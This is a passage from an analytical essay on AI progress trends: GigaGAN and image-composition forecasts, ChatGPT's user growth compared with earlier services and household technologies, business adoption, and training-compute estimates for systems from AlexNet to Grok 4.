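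GANs could also be trained on web-scale data. In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) recalled that the standard method had changed "overnight" with DALL-E 2, and asked whether GANs had reached their limit. Enlarging a leading GAN made its training unstable. They redesigned it, partly by adding the attention layers common in diffusion models, and trained the result, GigaGAN, with a billion parameters on billions of web images. Its zero-shot FID of 9.09 was better than DALL-E 2's, and it generated a 512-pixel image in 0.13 seconds, while GLIDE had needed 15 seconds for a 256-pixel one.

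*StyleGAN-T* (2023) reported a similar but weaker result two months earlier. Its GAN matched diffusion models on images 64 pixels wide, but its FID nearly doubled at 256 pixels.

GigaGAN still trailed Imagen and Parti, and it came after other researchers had shown what was possible. But the best GAN's zero-shot FID had fallen from 26.94 to 9.09 in 16 months. Without diffusion models, the shift to web-scale data would probably still have produced a large improvement, perhaps about a year later. GLIDE added a method that trained stably at that scale and could be steered with guidance, which is why most developers adopted it first.

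### Forecasts and the image composition bet

Researchers made few predictions that anyone could check. In February 2021, Ramesh and colleagues suggested that scale might drive further progress, but gave no date or score. That May, Dhariwal and Nichol made a more specific proposal, which was to steer a diffusion model with captions by using a version of CLIP that could process noisy images. Seven months later, Nichol and colleagues tested this in GLIDE and found that people preferred images made with classifier-free guidance, another way of steering diffusion with captions.

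The best-known public forecast concerned composition, meaning whether a program puts the right objects in the right relation to each other. DALL-E 2 was poor at this. It often mixed up the colours when given the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", and GLIDE did better. OpenAI's researchers suspected that this was because CLIP's summary of a picture does not record which property belongs to which object. DALL-E 2 also struggled to write legible words.

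In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter $100 that larger models would fix such errors within three years. They agreed on five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. A program would make ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was right in every detail.

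Alexander claimed victory that September with pictures from Imagen that showed robots in place of the people, and withdrew the claim after readers disputed it. In July 2025 he claimed victory again, with pictures from GPT-4o, whose image generator OpenAI had released in March. The forecast was correct, about two months before its deadline. FID was not useful for predicting the timing, since the zero-shot record fell by almost a third in the two months after DALL-E 2, but models took nearly three more years to get composition right. The result is also weak evidence on whether scale alone was enough, because OpenAI has published little about how GPT-4o's image generator works.

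### FID in 2026

Researchers were still reporting the COCO score in November 2026. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) describes two small image models, with 218 million and 554 million parameters, that scored 19.34 and 18.74. A model of similar size from 2024 scored 27.88. In the record above, all three would fall between DALL-E and GLIDE, in 2021.

The team's explanation is that the test favours training data that resembles COCO. Three-quarters of their 36 million training pairs had captions averaging 100 tokens, compared with 17 for COCO, and many of the remaining images were stylised art instead of photographs. Their models are also far smaller than the best-known models of 2022. FID is still useful for comparing small models on similar data, but a forecaster could not learn anything about the image models people use by extending the 2022 trend line to 2026.

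## ChatGPT's user growth, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and newspapers soon reported that it had gained 100 million users in two months, faster than any app before it. ChatGPT became famous for this growth, but user numbers don't directly measure what a program can do, as image errors, Go ranks and protein scores do. The model might have been much more able than its predecessors, or far more people might have started using abilities that already existed. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because a model can improve without the public noticing, and an old one can suddenly become popular.

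### What OpenAI had already released

By late 2022 OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for two years through an application programming interface (API), which lets programmers' software send text to the model and receive a reply. In January 2022 OpenAI added InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions instead of just continuing a text.

For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (MIT Technology Review, 2023), Will Douglas Heaven interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, called it "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors and said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, a cofounder, said the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially. Companies usually advertise their advances, so these statements are good evidence that ChatGPT brought no jump in general ability.

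According to its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, an update of GPT-3, that had finished training in early 2022. People wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with InstructGPT's examples, rewritten as dialogue. The model first learned to imitate this material. Trainers then ranked several possible replies to the same message from best to worst, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, further training adjusted the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI had already used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, for InstructGPT, and the only change was the use of dialogue.

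Training on dialogue did make a difference. OpenAI asked InstructGPT and ChatGPT about when Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be here, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506 and then imagined what he would have made of the modern country. OpenAI chose this example itself, so it doesn't show how often the two models differed this much. But Liam Fedus, who also worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect, and Schulman said ChatGPT was better at working out what a person wanted. OpenAI published no scores for this that could be compared with those of earlier chatbots, so nobody can say how many years of progress the improvement represented.

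The same week, OpenAI also gave programmers access to davinci-003, a related GPT-3.5 model that had learned from human feedback too, according to VentureBeat. Rival companies had similar chatbots but had not made them widely available. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* mentions Google's LaMDA, which one Google researcher believed was sentient, and DeepMind's Sparrow, which could search the internet.

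Two months after the launch, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected to the public's view of ChatGPT as a unique breakthrough far ahead of everyone else. Fortune (2023) reported that AI researchers generally agreed with him, although some people criticised him for seeming to belittle his employer's rivals. The magazine's cover story that month, *The inside story of ChatGPT*, compared the chatbot to the Netscape browser and the iPod, which were not the first products of their kind but were the first that the general public took up.

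### What its makers expected

OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and released it mainly to collect feedback. Fedus told Heaven that the team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". He knew that many earlier general-purpose chatbots had failed, though a private test had given the team some confidence. Schulman expected the chatbot to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public. Leike said months later that the team still did not understand why it had spread.

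Some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an employee's account quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023). OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days, so even the highest guess was too low by at least a factor of ten. The story emerged a year later from one employee, and nobody has published the full list of guesses. But it fits what the four makers told Heaven. The people who knew the model best badly underestimated how many people would want to use it, though its abilities did not surprise them.

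OpenAI had changed several things at once. ChatGPT was free, had a simple chat window, required no programming, and was better at conversation. Without a comparison that changes one of these at a time, we can't tell which mattered most. But GPT-3 had been available for two years without attracting a comparable audience, which suggests that easy access mattered a lot.

### The claim of 100 million users

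Rick Korzekwa's *How popular is ChatGPT?* (2023), an analysis for AI Impacts, traced two well-known figures for ChatGPT's early growth to their sources. The claim that it gained one million users in under a week came from a single tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. News reports that it reached 100 million users in two months all seemed to rely on data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. Korzekwa could not find a detailed report. He had seen claims that the 100 million figure was inferred from other data, such as total visits, and might be too high, but he found no source that had made such an inference, and he provisionally accepted the figure.

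The claim that ChatGPT's growth set a record has a weaker basis. An analyst at the investment bank UBS said, "We cannot remember an app scaling at this pace." Korzekwa considers this a reasonable, hedged remark that news reports then turned into a definite claim of a record.

*Inside OpenAI*, a newsletter article by Gergely Orosz (2023), reports that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. OpenAI itself announced 100 million weekly users on 6 November, nearly a year after the launch. Both figures can be right, because a monthly count includes people who try the chatbot once out of curiosity, while a weekly count mostly includes people who keep returning.

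Korzekwa compared ChatGPT with other popular services by counting the days from launch to each milestone. Some figures are interpolated between known values, and most count monthly users.

| Service | Launch | Days to 1 million | Days to 10 million | Days to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | February 2004 | 331 | 950 | 1,608 |
| Twitter | July 2006 | 670 | 955 | 1,903 |
| Instagram | October 2010 | 61 | 362 | 854 |
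| Pokémon GO (downloads) | July 2016 | – | 7 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 4 | – | 61 |

Pokémon GO, a mobile game released in 2016, grew more than twice as fast as ChatGPT. It stays ahead after adjusting for the number of internet users, which less than doubled between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT was not the fastest to a million users either, since Instagram's Android version passed a million on its first day in 2012.

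Pokémon GO's figure counts downloads, which can far outnumber users. According to *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), by the AI research group Epoch AI, people downloaded ChatGPT's app 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025, when ChatGPT had at most about 800 million weekly users. Pokémon GO had also benefited from months of publicity, while Korzekwa found no news articles about ChatGPT from before its launch. He still concluded that ChatGPT had not set an outright record, but thought it remarkable that it had beaten nearly every other service with no marketing.

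Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, grew even faster, passing 100 million sign-ups within about five days of its launch in July 2023. People could join with their existing Instagram accounts, so Threads could draw on an established user base that ChatGPT didn't have. Threads also launched too late to affect whether ChatGPT held the record in January 2023.

How many years early was ChatGPT? Before Pokémon GO, the record for reaching 100 million users fell from Facebook's 1,608 days to Instagram's 854, which is 0.91 halvings in 6.7 years, or 0.137 a year. ChatGPT's 61 days is a further 3.8 halvings, and it came 12.2 years after Instagram:

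3.8 ÷ 0.137 − 12.2 = about 16 years

By this calculation ChatGPT was a substantial discontinuity. But if Pokémon GO's downloads count, the game was about 31 years early and ChatGPT did not set a record. The result also depends heavily on the scale. A straight line through the raw number of days reaches zero in 2018, so by that trend ChatGPT was late. None of these figures is reliable, because the trend has only two points and the list contains only services that Korzekwa already knew were successful.

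### Older technologies

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, from mid-2025, makes a comparison over a longer period, using data on the percentage of American households that had electricity, telephones, microwave ovens and similar inventions. Electricity took about four decades to go from no homes to 70% of them, and the telephone took about six.

Epoch AI measured how long each technology took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households, fitted a line to each set of times and extended the lines to 2022. The time to reach 70% fell from around 40 years in 1900 to 17 in 2000. On these trends, a technology introduced in 2022 should take about 8 years to reach 10% of the population, 10.5 to reach 30%, 12 to reach 50% and 13 to reach 70%.

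The share of Americans using ChatGPT weekly reached 10% just under two years after its launch and 30% about six months later. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide by the US share of visits to its website, which it put at 15.7% when estimating daily use. At that share, 30% of the US population corresponds to about 650 million weekly users worldwide, which ChatGPT probably reached in June or July 2025, within a couple of months of Epoch AI's date. A late 2025 poll by Epoch AI and the polling firm Blue Rose Research is a more direct check because it doesn't depend on website visits. About 35% of registered voters said they had used ChatGPT in the past week.

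ChatGPT therefore reached 10% six years sooner than predicted, and 30% eight years sooner. Its lead over the trend is the time the trend would have taken to produce the same reductions. The time to 70% had been shrinking by 0.23 years per calendar year, and the time to 30% had been shrinking more slowly. Even at 0.23 years per year, cutting eight years from the time to 30% would take about 35 years, so ChatGPT was at least that far ahead of trend at that level. At 10%, the formula gives no finite answer, because the fitted time for older technologies to reach 10% of households was rising slightly.

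The lines are less certain than these numbers make them look. Epoch AI kept only the few technologies that had reached all four levels in its data. This excluded the internet, which had not reached 70% when the data ended in 2005. Most of the technologies it kept were household appliances and consumer electronics, and Epoch AI itself doubts that these are the best comparison for a chatbot.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming made a closer comparison using a US survey in August 2024, which found that 39% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, including chatbots and image generators. The internet had reached about 20% of people two years after its first mass-market product, and personal computers about 20% after three. At work, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the PC. The survey asked individuals about their use, so it avoids the difference between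 households and people that affects Epoch AI's figures.

### How fair the comparisons are

Epoch AI's figures count a whole household as adopters if it has one telephone but count ChatGPT users individually, which understates how quickly ChatGPT spread by comparison. If a tenth of Americans use ChatGPT and are spread randomly across households of 2.5 people, about 23% of households include a user. ChatGPT would therefore have reached 10% of households even sooner than it reached 10% of people.

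Price has the opposite effect, and probably a larger one. A family had to buy a refrigerator or pay an electrician to wire the house, but anyone with a phone can use ChatGPT for free. Users had already paid for the expensive parts, the phone and the internet connection. Epoch AI thinks better infrastructure is probably part of why newer technologies spread faster.

ChatGPT's growth looks much less unusual if only paying users are counted. Epoch AI puts their number at 20 million worldwide in April 2025, around the time that free and paid use together was approaching 30% of Americans. Even if every subscriber had been American, they would have made up 6% of the population. By December 2026, after four years, OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users. A third of them would have to be American for paid use to have reached 10% of the country, and OpenAI has not published the American share.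 Paid use may still reach 10% well before the eight years that the old trend predicts, but its lead over that trend is much smaller and less certain than that of free use.

Regular use is a stricter measure of adoption than ownership, but the threshold for ChatGPT is low. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts anyone who sent at least one message in the past seven days as an active user. Survey results also depend on the question. In Epoch AI's data from late 2025, more than half of both men and women had used at least one AI tool in the past week, but only 38.9% of people said they used such tools once or twice a week or more.

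Comparing adoption among older Americans avoids most of these problems, because it counts individuals throughout and looks at a group that usually adopts technology late. In an Epoch AI poll, about 34% of Americans aged 65 or over said they had used an AI service in the past week. About 35% of that age group were online in 2007, and between 30% and 40% owned a smartphone around 2015 or 2016. If the count starts in 1995 for the internet and with the iPhone in 2007 for smartphones, older people took about twelve years to reach that level of internet use, eight or nine to reach it for smartphone ownership and three for AI use. Smartphones cost money and the chatbot did not, but the internet and AI figures both measure use.

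The starting dates are also debatable, since ChatGPT was not the first language model. Counting from GPT-3 in mid-2020 adds about two and a half years, which makes the time to 10% of Americans about four and a half years and the time to 30% about five, still roughly half the predicted times. Google's search engine, which has billions of users, was using transformers before ChatGPT existed, so by that standard the technology had already spread. Counting from the earliest language models would make the spread of AI take several decades.

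But older technologies also had early versions. Hobbyists were buying personal computers in the 1970s, and researchers were using the internet long before 1995. The most even-handed comparison starts with the first version of each technology that an ordinary person could easily use, as Bick, Blandin and Deming did, and ChatGPT spread fast by that measure. It spread faster than the older technologies in every comparison except the one based on payment, where the data are too limited to tell. The size of its lead does not hold up, because a free website will nearly always spread faster than something people have to buy and install.

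### From 100 million to 1.2 billion

The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives several of the later weekly figures. An AFP report published by CTV News gives the figure for 31 July 2026, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the one for 29 September.

| Date | Weekly users | New users per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | – |
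| February 2025 | 400 million | 20 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 50 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | about 20 million |
| End of July 2026 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| End of September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The July figure counts active users of all OpenAI's products, including its programming tool Codex, and most of the figures are round numbers that the company gave as "more than" a milestone. Rounding and differing definitions may therefore explain part of the gain of 200 million users in August and September. In November IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gave the total as 1.2 billion under a headline about 200 million new users in two months. OpenAI had already announced that total five weeks earlier, so the report shows no clear growth in October. In early December the company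 still gave the figure as "more than 1.2 billion".

Loose statements by the company can also mislead. In April 2025, Altman suggested that the user base had doubled in a few weeks, after a new image feature became popular, and that one in ten people in the world used OpenAI's systems (Fortune, 2025). That would be about 800 million people, a number that ChatGPT's weekly user count did not reach until October.

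OpenAI had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but reached that number seven months late. The target was reasonable given the trend, since weekly users doubled between February and October 2025, and continuing at that pace would have produced a billion in the last days of December. Steady growth of 50 million users a month would have reached a billion in February 2026, still five months too early. Both projections were wrong because growth slowed by more than half just after October.

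Other companies' chatbots explain part of the slowdown. Epoch AI found that between August and November 2025 the number of monthly users of Google's Gemini grew by about 30%, compared with 5% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's user count therefore understates the spread of chatbots in general. Fewer Americans were also starting to use AI tools. The share who used them at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% to 38.9% between June and November 2025, so the US may take much longer to get from 30% to 50% than it took to reach 30%.

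By December 2025, India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the US. OpenAI reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in percentage terms, in Africa and Asia since July 2023. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a growing share of messages, though younger users still sent most of them.

ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, after about three and a half years. Facebook took about eight and a half years to reach the same number, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Facebook opened in February 2004 and announced its billionth user in October 2012, so CTV News's figure of six years is too short.

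ChatGPT gained most of that lead in its first two months. Facebook took more than four years to reach 100 million users and a little over four more to reach a billion. ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months and a billion about three years and five months later. After its first 100 million users, it grew only somewhat faster than Facebook had, even though far more people were online by then. This looks like a jump followed by the ordinary growth of a very successful service. The jump depended on the product being free and usable as soon as people heard of it.

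### Slower use by businesses

Companies took up OpenAI's products more slowly than individuals did. In February 2025, OpenAI had over 400 million weekly users and 2 million paying business users, Fortune reported. A year later, it had 900 million weekly users and more than 9 million paying business users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Paying business users increased about 4.5-fold while weekly users a little more than doubled, but there was still only about one paying business user for every hundred weekly users.

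The newer work products also have far fewer users than ChatGPT as a whole. In September 2026, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported more than 35 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work, a version of ChatGPT that connects to other applications. That is about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. About 2.5 million businesses used OpenAI's products, up from just over 2 million in July.

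ChatGPT's paying customers increased by about 70% between February and December 2026, from about 59 million (50 million individual subscribers and 9 million business users) to more than 100 million. The totals OpenAI announced, more than 50 million subscribers in February and more than 100 million in December, aren't directly comparable because the first covered only individual plans and the second also includes businesses (Hamza Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The paying share of weekly users fell from 5.5% in January 2024 to 4% in April 2025, then rose to about 8% by December 2026.

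Some measures make business use look much wider. Ramp, which issues corporate credit cards, tracks how many of its American customers pay for AI. Epoch AI adjusted the figures to match the mix of industries in the economy and found that nearly 40% of businesses were paying by mid-2025. It warned that Ramp's customers may adopt new technology earlier than other firms. The measure also has the same weakness as the household figures, since a company of a thousand people counts as an adopter if it has one subscription.

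Many employees use chatbots for work without waiting for their employers to provide them. In Epoch AI's poll, 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it to help with their work, but only 18% said that their job gave them access to a chatbot, and another 18% were unsure. Counts of business subscriptions miss much of this use. Possible obstacles to wider use listed by Epoch AI include regulation, a shortage of computing power, and the need for companies to learn how to use AI well and reorganise their work around it, but almost none of these affect a person deciding whether to use a free chatbot website.

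OpenAI's revenue grew more steadily than ChatGPT's user count. Its annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) was $13 billion in August 2025 and growing about 4.3-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that at this rate it would reach about $21 billion by the end of the year, and in mid-December it was $19 billion. The gradualists in the dispute over GPT-3 had expected revenue to grow smoothly once it began, and these few months fit that expectation. But forecasters could only extrapolate the trend once OpenAI had a product that millions of people were willing to pay for.

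## Computing power behind the jumps

Several of the systems behind the six events were much larger than anything their rivals had built, so the jumps in results may simply reflect greater resources. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest resource to compare across fields.

Researchers estimate it in two ways. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applies both to AlexNet. One way is to count the operations. The network saw 1.2 million photographs about 90 times each. Each viewing took 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, which is 1.5 billion operations, and learning from the result tripled that:

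1.2 million × 90 × 1.5 billion × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations

The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the program used. For two graphics cards running for five and a half days at a third of their top speed, this also gives about 5 × 10^17 operations.

OpenAI found that the two methods often agree closely when a paper gives enough detail to use both. Some papers leave out details, so researchers have to make assumptions. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database, gives its most confident estimates a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction, and its most speculative ones a factor of about thirty, so ratios below three between estimates mean little. The estimates cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it.

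### Estimates for the six events

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, using GPT-3.5 for ChatGPT. The last column compares each system with the trend for AI as a whole, a line that *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted to about 100 notable systems. The line rises about 4.4-fold a year, from 10^15 operations in 2010 to 6 × 10^22 in early 2022.

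| System | Training compute | Largest earlier system in its field | Ratio | Years ahead of the general line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10^17 | Google feature learner, 6.0 × 10^17 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3.8 × 10^20 | SmooCT (poker), 6.9 × 10^16 | 5,500 | 2.9 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 1.9 × 10^21 | AlphaGo Fan | 5 | 3.7 |
| AlphaGo Master | 3.4 × 10^20 | AlphaGo Lee | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 6.5 × 10^20 | AlphaGo Lee | 0.3 | 1.2 |
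| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Meena, 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 3.0 × 10^21 | AlphaFold, 1.0 × 10^20 | 30 | 0.8 behind |
| DALL-E 2 | 3.4 × 10^23 | DALL-E, 4.7 × 10^22 | 7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Minerva (Google), 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

AlexNet used slightly less compute than a Google network trained on unlabelled images a few months earlier, and about nine times as much as the largest network from the Swiss laboratory that built DanNet.

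AlphaGo's ratio of 5,500 is too high because Epoch AI's list omits the Go networks of 2014 and 2015. Even so, the first AlphaGo used more compute than any earlier system on the list in any field, though only about a quarter more than a Google language model from 2014.

GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as Turing-NLG and took about 19 times as much compute to train. But Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, had already used a third as much compute as GPT-3. AlphaFold 2 used 30 times as much as the first AlphaFold, which had competed two years earlier. This was close to ordinary growth, since the general trend is a 19-fold increase in two years. GPT-3, which came out six months before AlphaFold 2, had used a hundred times as much compute.

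Leads in compute do not always match leads in results. AlexNet's result was three to six years ahead of trend, while its compute was about one and a half years ahead. For AlphaGo, both leads were around three to four years. GPT-3 was about three years ahead in compute but only one or two years ahead on the best language benchmarks. AlphaFold 2 was four to eight years ahead in results but used less compute than a typical notable system of its time.

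Epoch AI puts the image generator Imagen at 1.5 × 10^22 training operations, about a twentieth of DALL-E 2's total, yet Imagen had the better FID. Imagen also used an existing language model, T5, which had taken 3.3 × 10^22 operations to train. Counting T5 toward Imagen's total, DALL-E 2 still used seven times as many operations as Imagen, and Parti used about eleven times as many to reach almost the same FID as Imagen.

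### How fast the largest runs grew

OpenAI's 2018 analysis first drew wide attention to the growth of training compute. It found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post for AI Impacts two months later, gives 3.5 months. The compute used in these runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Moore's law, by which computing power doubles about every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase over that period. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

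Later researchers found slower growth. Alex Lyzhov noted in 2021 that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and argued that growth had stalled. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. They found that compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, with no visible jump in the amount of compute when the rate changed.

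They also proposed a separate group of very large systems, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute started 100 to 1,000 times above the older trend and doubled about every ten months. They thought earlier studies disagreed because each had fitted one line to a small sample that mixed the two groups. But they had first sorted the systems by intuition, and said they were not confident in the distinction. Epoch AI has since recommended a figure of four- to fivefold growth a year, both for notable systems and for the largest ones.

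AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero account for much of the disagreement. *Tracking large-scale AI models*, a 2024 Epoch AI report by Rahman, Owen and You, estimates that both used more than 10^23 operations in training, over ten times as many as any earlier system, and finds no other model of that size until Meena in 2020. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line through the record-setting systems, it fitted much better without these two.

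Both programs made their own training data by playing against themselves. To choose each move, AlphaGo Zero searched ahead, which took around 500 times as much calculation as training the network on the resulting position. Self-play games can also run on separate chips at the same time, so DeepMind could use far more hardware than most training methods of the period allowed. Carey estimated that the whole experiment cost up to about $10 million, including perhaps $3 million for the final run.

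Epoch AI's current table gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10^20 operations, about 250 times less than the 1.6 × 10^23 implied by Carey's figure. The new number probably leaves out the self-play. The larger number is the better measure of resources because DeepMind had to pay for the self-play, although counting only the training makes AlphaGo Zero easier to compare with AlexNet, whose photographs also took work to collect and label. By the larger number, AlphaGo Zero was about five years ahead of the general trend.

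The choice of figure also changes the growth rate. With the smaller figure, compute grew 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and doubled every 5.8 months, almost exactly the pace that Sevilla and colleagues found. If OpenAI's series had stopped at Xception, a Google vision network from October 2016, the doubling time would have been about five months. So OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time depends heavily on a few very large runs at the end of the series.

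### The same accuracy for less compute

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained AlexNet and later networks on ImageNet and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It reached the target in 4 passes through the photographs instead of 90, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute required halved every 16 months, while Moore's law made the same calculation only about 11 times cheaper over the same period.

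The measured gain is sensitive to small choices. After 62 passes through the training data, AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy, and stopping it there would cut the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Changing the size of the training steps more smoothly made many later networks two to four times more efficient on this test. At ResNet's higher accuracy, the gain was tenfold in four years, nearly the same yearly rate. Efficiency in translation improved much faster, 61-fold in three years.

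These figures take AlexNet as the starting point, so they measure how much the compute needed to match its accuracy has fallen and leave out AlexNet's own contribution. To include that, researchers would have to know how much compute the hand-designed programs of 2011 would have needed to reach the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown did not try to calculate this. No team had come close with the older methods, and scaling them up to that level might have taken an impractical amount of compute. They give a similar example from Go, where enlarging DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for video games, until it played like AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo did.

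"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" suggests that a new capability may represent a 100-fold gain in efficiency or more. Although that is an informed guess, the 44-fold figure clearly understates the contribution of ideas relative to hardware, because it counts the ideas that improved on AlexNet and none of the ideas in AlexNet.

Hernandez and Brown also multiplied the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency. Up to 2018, compute had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency 25-fold, so "effective compute" had grown 7.5 million-fold. Results would look smoother plotted against effective compute than against time, partly because researchers infer the efficiency gains from the results. With the smaller count for AlphaGo Zero, the 7.5 million would shrink to about 35,000.

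### Is a jump in spending a break?

Christiano guessed that progress in Go would look unremarkable when plotted against money, and the idea can be generalized. Suppose results improve smoothly with compute. If one developer suddenly spends ten times more on compute than anyone else, its result will look like a leap on a graph of results by year but will fall on the curve on a graph of results by compute. On this view, the only break in the trend was in spending.

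The expected size of such a leap depends on how fast compute normally grows in the field. If it grows 4.4-fold a year, a tenfold increase equals 1.6 years of progress and a hundredfold increase 3.1 years, while a ten-year lead would take a 2.7-million-fold increase. At the pace before 2010, when compute doubled every 21 months, a tenfold increase equaled nearly six years of progress, and a fiftyfold increase was enough for ten. Spending can therefore cause a large discontinuity mainly in a field where nobody has been spending much, which is also where Christiano expects leaps.

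Computing power explains GPT-3 best, because OpenAI researchers had already published a curve of loss against compute and GPT-3 landed on it. It explains AlphaGo only partly, since AlphaGo was stronger than its rivals even on a single graphics card. It does not explain AlphaFold 2, which far outperformed everyone else with an ordinary amount of compute. It also explains AlexNet poorly, because the Google network that used more compute did not produce a comparable result, and nobody had a curve for the older methods that extrapolated to an error of 16%.

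Even where the argument works, a programmer or a government planning for the next five years needs to know when a system will arrive. They can get a date from a curve of results against compute only if they also know when somebody will pay for the next point on it. No such forecast existed for AlexNet or AlphaGo. OpenAI published its series of training runs in 2018, after both events.

If the computing power of the largest training runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of May 2020 would have used about 9 × 10^25 operations, 300 times as many as GPT-3. In 2018, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest run would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, and would exceed what any private company could afford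 in about four years and what the US government could afford in five or six. He treated these as upper limits on how long the trend could last, and it slowed well before then.

GPT-3's training compute was within a factor of 1.5 of the slower-growing trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to very large systems in 2022, though their data included GPT-3.

One useful clue for observers was the gap in compute between a field's largest system and the largest in all of AI. Just before AlphaGo, the largest game-playing system on Epoch AI's list was over 4,000 times smaller than the largest system of any kind. The largest biology system was 3,000 times smaller just before AlphaFold 2, and the largest image generator was about 50 times smaller before DALL-E 2. Such gaps show where a rich newcomer can leap ahead, but they don't show when that will happen. They are also a poor guide to the size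 of the leap, since AlphaFold 2 used only a hundredth of the compute that GPT-3 had already used.

A jump that came from higher spending on compute is still a break in the trend over time. Plotting results against compute helps explain the break and judge whether it could happen again, which depends on how much further spending can rise.

### Tenfold increases at 2026 budgets

Ten times AlexNet's computing power would have taken twenty gaming cards. The largest known training run is now that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, or a billion times AlexNet's total. Companies publish little about their newest models, so larger runs may exist.

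Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest training run of December 2026 would use nearly ten times as much compute as Grok 4, so a tenfold increase would not break the trend. A jump like GPT-3's over Turing-NLG would require a run well above the trend, perhaps 5 × 10^28 operations.

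The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of that speed. If Colossus 2 did nothing else, it could finish a run ten times the size of Grok 4's in 11 to 18 weeks. A run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's would take two to three and a half years. Runs of more than a year are unlikely under current conditions, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. A developer could spread the work over several data centres, but few companies have several of that size.

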